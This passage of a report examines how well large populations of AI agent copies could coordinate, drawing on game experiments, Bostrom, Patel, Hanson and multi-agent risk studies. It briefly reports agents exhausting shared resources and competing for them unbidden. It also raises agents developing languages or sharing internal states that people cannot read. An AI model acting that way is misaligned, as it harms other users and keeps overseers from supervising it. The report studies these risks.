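Part of the decline follows from the rules of the games. In the common fund, a player who contributes one unit gets back 2/*n*, where *n* is the size of the group. That is a net loss of 0.5 units in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64. The incentive to be selfish is therefore stronger in larger groups, whoever writes the strategies. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of cooperative players, who then earn enough for others to copy them.

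Results also depended on the model. In the harvesting game, Claude's and GPT's strategies did well in groups of 64, but Gemini's handled groups of that size badly and reached only half of the possible welfare, even though the instructions called for every strategy to serve the group.

A single-agent baseline would make no sense here, because there is no common task for one agent to do. The results are little help in judging whether an orchestrator or peers would build a better program. They are more relevant to AI assistants that serve many users and draw on the same limited service. Copies working for one developer have less reason to exploit each other, but they can still exhaust shared resources, as Cursor's agents did with their machine's disk.

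## Whether results from small teams carry over to very large AI populations

The experiments described so far used at most about a thousand agents, and Kim and colleagues' comparison of central and peer teams used at most nine. Writers on the future of AI imagine millions or billions of copies, and several expect them to coordinate far more easily than people do. They argue from what copying makes possible rather than from trials with teams, so each premise needs checking against the trial results.

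### The case for easy coordination

The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed the advantages of digital minds in a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014), quoted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Software can be copied exactly, as many times as the hardware allows. A "copy clan", a group of nearly identical programs with one goal, would avoid the problems that conflicting goals cause in human groups. A billion copies could synchronise their databases periodically, so that each knew everything any of them had learned in the past hour. Bostrom adds that minds can exchange memories directly only if they store them in the same format.

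The book also discusses collective superintelligence, which is an ability of a group. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group commentary, suggests that collective intelligence is more a way of working faster or better than a separate kind of intelligence. On that view, a billion copies of an AI are an achievement only if they get more done than a few would.

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a Google in which copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replace all 30,000 middle managers. None of the copies would pursue private aims at the company's expense. A central "mega-Sundar" would send out specialised copies and absorb what they learned through summaries, shared internal representations or changes to its weights. Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again" because the copies would exchange internal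 representations directly.

Patel is only 25% sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work, and he is writing about future systems that can do almost anything a person can. Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* quoted the essay in January 2025, before most of the experiments on agent teams. Sotala and Valpola had already explored the idea of merging minds in 2012, according to *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences*.

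*The Age of Em*, by the economist Robin Hanson (2016), is the fullest account of copied minds, though its minds are emulations of human brains, or "ems". In Hanson's scenario, all the copies of one person form a clan, whose members trust each other more than family members or identical twins do. Managers run at faster speeds than their subordinates, so they can direct more of them. Hanson still expects coordination to take effort. Copies diverge from the moment of copying, and newly copied teams soon develop their own cultures. Firms are larger than today's and put more effort into coordination, and shifting coalitions of clans make lobbying expensive.

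### The case for lasting friction

Hanson also directly criticised the idea that copies would act as one. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, had argued that competition would favour groups of copies whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. To keep the copies loyal, their owner could test them thoroughly, delete each one after a short period of work, and start a fresh one from the same saved state.

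In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that minds with identical values can still coordinate badly. As the parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, their values may drift, and finding and correcting the drift could be expensive. Copies that have learned different jobs may also be impossible to merge into one mind that does all of them well. The copy that is best on average may be worse at every job than the specialist for that job. Hanson argues that property rights, contracts and trade already deliver most of the gains Shulman describes, at low cost. He concedes that workers copied from the same trained mind would coordinate a bit better, and expects this to make organisations somewhat larger.

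Local knowledge is another source of friction. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in the 1940s that no central planner can collect everything that people on the spot know. AI could weaken this obstacle, because agents can write down what human workers leave unrecorded and a central system can process far more of it. This favours Patel's picture, although somebody on the spot still has to notice that a fact is worth reporting.

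Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, consider agents that are all controlled by one organisation, the case most favourable to coordination. They still expect agents to lose information in messages, misjudge what other agents know, and reinforce each other's errors. In a hypothetical example, an agent that manages a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is no longer about to fail. An agent that writes public announcements takes the word to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power normally, and the surge in demand causes a second blackout.

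These examples show how a failure could happen, but not how often. Reid and colleagues attribute most of these failures to unreliable models, so more reliable models might prevent many of them.

### Whether copies know what other copies know

Copies of one model share what they learned in training, but each has its own context. Bostrom's hourly synchronisation would have to pass information from each copy's context to the others. If a billion copies each wrote a note of 1,000 tokens every hour, the hour's notes would total a trillion tokens, enough to fill a million of today's largest context windows. A copy could search the notes instead of reading them all, but it would have to know what to look for. In the company report, an agent calculating market shares would search for a warning about Company 7's revenue only if it already doubted the figure.

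The developer could also train the model on the notes, which is one version of Patel's merging. Every copy would then have the knowledge in its weights, where it takes up no context. This suits lasting lessons, such as the ways in which half-year reports resemble annual ones, but not facts about the present, such as which agent is editing a file, because they would be out of date long before training finished.

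Copies of one language model meet Bostrom's condition about formats better than brain emulations would, because their weights are identical. Hanson's objection applies once the copies are trained further for different jobs. A model that combines their weight changes may do each job worse than the copy trained for that job.

Agents must also make good use of the information they get. In Pappu and colleagues' experiments, agents received the expert's reasons but still averaged the expert's view with their own.

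### Whether shared aims prevent conflicts

Agreement on a goal isn't enough to coordinate agents. In the coding experiments, the agents were all trying to get the same program to work, but they still claimed the same tasks and overwrote each other's files.

Suppose 1,000 agents face a list of 1,000 equally useful tasks, and each picks one at random without seeing what the others pick. The expected share of tasks that at least one agent picks is

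1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 63%.

If 1,000 agents each pick one of 1,000 tasks at random, about 370 tasks get no agent, while many others get two or more. Agents that are copies and reason alike may do much worse than this, because they could all decide that the first task matters most. If each agent instead claimed a different task on a shared list, all 1,000 tasks would be covered. This would work just as well for agents with different aims, provided that they respected the claims.

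Anthropic's compiler project supports Hanson's point about property rights. Its claim files worked like small, temporary property rights, and they prevented most duplication as long as there were enough separate tasks.

Shared aims also help because a manager need not worry that a worker is hiding mistakes to win a promotion. But copies with the same weights can receive different instructions. Reid and colleagues describe agents that each serve one department, such as finance or personnel, and compete for limited resources even though nobody told them to. Patel himself expects a worse conflict of interest between AI managers who know everything about the firm and shareholders who know almost nothing.

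Shulman's method of replacing copies before their values drift resembles current practice, since agents in the compiler project began every session with an empty context. Replacing copies also discards their experience. Hanson estimates that copies made for a single day's work would cut costs by a factor of two or three, but they would lose the chance to learn from their tasks. Language model agents can keep some of what they learn by leaving notes for their successors.

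### Whether a stronger model needs the team less

A stronger model can do more alone, which reduces the gain from a team, but it may also write clearer instructions and notice more conflicts. The evidence does not yet show which effect is larger. On the CooperBench programming tasks, splitting work between two peers did less harm with a newer model, but the tools had also improved.

Kim and colleagues found that more capable models generally did better, with success rising linearly with capability. They found no sign that coordination suddenly becomes worthwhile above some level of capability. The effect of capability also did not depend measurably on how efficient an arrangement was (*p* = 0.653), but this test is weak because it used a single efficiency figure for each arrangement, which could not show whether a stronger model wasted fewer turns.

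For a very large population, the comparison with a single agent matters less. If a report takes one agent an hour, 10,000 reports would take it more than a year, however good its work is, so anyone who needs them all by tomorrow has to run many agents.

Patel proposes using more computation to overcome the manager's limited attention. He thinks Google might reasonably spend 100 billion dollars a year on computation for mega-Sundar. But 30,000 copies of a manager would each have a separate context. If each sent the centre a daily report of 1,000 tokens, the reports would total 30 million tokens, about 30 times what one current model can read at once. More computation would let the centre read them in parts and combine the results, but the "single mind" would then contain its own hierarchy, with the same risk that a summary leaves out something important.

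### Stretching a formula to a thousand agents

Kim and colleagues' formula for the number of turns, *T* = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724, seems to offer a direct answer about large teams. For 1,000 agents it gives

*T* = 2.72 × 1,000.5^1.724 ≈ 400,000 turns.

That is about 400 turns per agent, compared with eight per agent in a team of three. The published uncertainty in the exponent gives a range of roughly 310,000 to 530,000 turns, so the estimate looks fairly precise.

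The range assumes that the formula has the right shape, but averages from a few small teams of different kinds can't establish that. Turns might instead grow in proportion to the number of workers, an assumption that fits the three-worker measurements exactly. Orchestrator-worker teams took 27.7 turns with three workers, or about 9.2 per worker, so 1,000 workers would take about 9,200. Independent agents took 3.8 turns each, so 1,000 would take 3,800. Neither assumption is safe, but with estimates running from 3,800 to the formula's 400,000, the small-team results leave the number of turns for 1,000 workers very uncertain.

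The study's average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per task, spread over 400,000 turns, comes to one token for every 84 turns, so no such team could exist with that budget. Kim and colleagues conclude that teams face a "hard resource ceiling" beyond three or four agents, because each agent's share of the budget becomes too small to reason with. This follows when the budget stays fixed, but a company that adds agents normally adds computing power too.

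They leave open whether large groups would specialise and form hierarchies by themselves, or whether communication would overwhelm them.

### Ten thousand workers as peers or in a tree

Counting links gives a firmer comparison, because it needs no fitted formula. If 10,000 peers can all message each other, the number of links is

10,000 × 9,999 ÷ 2 = 49,995,000.

In a tree where each manager has ten subordinates, 10,000 workers need 1,000 managers, who need 100 managers, then ten, then one. That makes 1,111 managers and 11,110 links, and a worker's report goes up four levels to reach the top.

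If each of four levels loses 5% of what matters in the reports, 0.95⁴, or about 81%, reaches the top. With a loss of 1% per level, about 96% would reach the top, and with a loss of 20%, only about 41% would. These rates are only illustrations, since none of the studies measured the loss in a hierarchy this large.

| Arrangement of 10,000 workers | Managers | Links | Reports each reader gets per round | Share surviving at 5% loss per step |
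|---|---|---|---|---|
| All peers linked | 0 | 49,995,000 | 9,999 | 95% |
| Tree, ten subordinates each | 1,111 | 11,110 | 10 | 81% |
| Tree, 100 subordinates each | 101 | 10,100 | 100 | 90% |

The full peer network needs about 4,500 times as many links as the tree, though the tree needs 11% more agents. The tree's managers also have to discard nearly everything they read. If each worker writes 1,000 tokens, the reports come to 10 million tokens, and the manager at the top reads ten summaries totalling 10,000 tokens, a thousandth of the original text. To keep 81% of what matters, managers at every level would therefore need very good judgement about what to leave out, even for details as small as "six months to June".

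Messages between workers lose more information. A message to a worker in another main branch travels up four levels and down four, so only 66% of the important information would arrive. If workers consulted each other at random, nine out of ten messages would take this route. A tree works much better when agents that depend on each other have the same manager, so whoever assigns the work has to know these dependencies.

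Peers don't need all 50 million links either. If each had ten contacts chosen at random, there would be 50,000 links, and a message could reach most of the population in four or five steps, compared with eight across the tree. But the short path is hard to find because no agent knows which of its contacts leads to the right recipient. If everyone forwarded everything instead, each agent would have to read 10 million tokens. A shared, searchable store avoids the forwarding, though agents still have to know what to search for.

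### What could make large populations easier to coordinate

Training could help most where agents fail for lack of practice. Moonshot's trained orchestrator is an early example, and Kim and colleagues suggest studying separate training for agents that direct work and agents that carry it out. But practice in small teams may not prepare a model for large ones. Practice in large teams is difficult because a training run with 10,000 agents on one project needs computation for all of them, and the project's final success or failure gives little evidence of which agents helped.

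Longer context windows would allow flatter trees. If every manager could handle 1,000 subordinates, two levels would be enough for a million workers. But if fuller windows raised the loss per level from 5% to 10%, two levels would preserve 81%, the same as four levels at 5%.

Agents might also share internal states, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Kim and colleagues think this could change how overhead grows with team size, because agents would no longer have to turn their reasoning into words. Sharing internal states could also prevent misunderstandings like the one about the "stable" substation. But the recipient would still have to process what it received, and a fuller message is not always better. Patel suggests in a footnote that having to express a thought in a limited number of tokens might usefully compress it.

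Sharing internal states would also make agents harder to supervise, because there would be no words for people to read. Reid and colleagues warn that even agents communicating in words could develop a language that people can't follow.

Automatic checks may be the most dependable improvement, because they don't use up any agent's attention. A test that rejects a broken program works the same way for ten agents as for 10,000, as long as the hardware can run it often enough. Simple checks can also protect reports. If a form requires a reporting period with every revenue figure, "six months to June" will stay with the figure at every level of a tree of agents that passes the form on unchanged. However, these checks have to be written before the error occurs, and many judgements, such as whether a market is worth entering, can't be checked automatically.

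### What could make them harder to coordinate

When all agents run the same model, they can all make the same mistake. Reid and colleagues imagine five agents that look for financial fraud in different ways but derive from one model. Criminals find wording that the model misreads, all five agents miss the fraud, and their agreement makes the system more confident. In a population of millions, a flaw that affects one case in 10,000 would cause the same mistake whichever copy handled that case. An attacker who found the flaw by experimenting on one copy could exploit it against all the others.

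A tree also depends on its managers. If each of the 1,111 managers is out of action 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, then at least one is out of action 67% of the time. Usually the loss cuts off only ten workers, but losing a manager just below the top cuts off 1,000. Copying makes it easy to replace a manager that has stopped. Hanson imagines ems could save a copy of themselves every five minutes of their own time. Replacement helps less when a manager is giving wrong instructions, because nobody may notice, and a fresh copy may make the same mistake.

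Most benchmarks leave out opponents and changing conditions. Reid and colleagues exclude hostile agents from their analysis, and Kim and colleagues note that current benchmarks lack long-term dependencies and real-world feedback. In a typical benchmark, the task stays the same until the team finishes, so a slow chain of command only delays the result.

Outside a benchmark, the delay could decide the result. If each level of the four-level tree reports once an hour, the top manager's information may be four hours old, and its orders may take another four hours to reach the workers. Peers can react at once to what they see, though without knowing what is happening elsewhere. Workers in a tree can have the same freedom in emergencies, but they will then sometimes act against the plan.

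Reid and colleagues advise retesting an agent after every software update, because other agents may have come to rely on its old behavior. When a whole population runs one model, an update changes every manager and worker at once, and a test on a small team may not show how 10,000 updated agents will work together.
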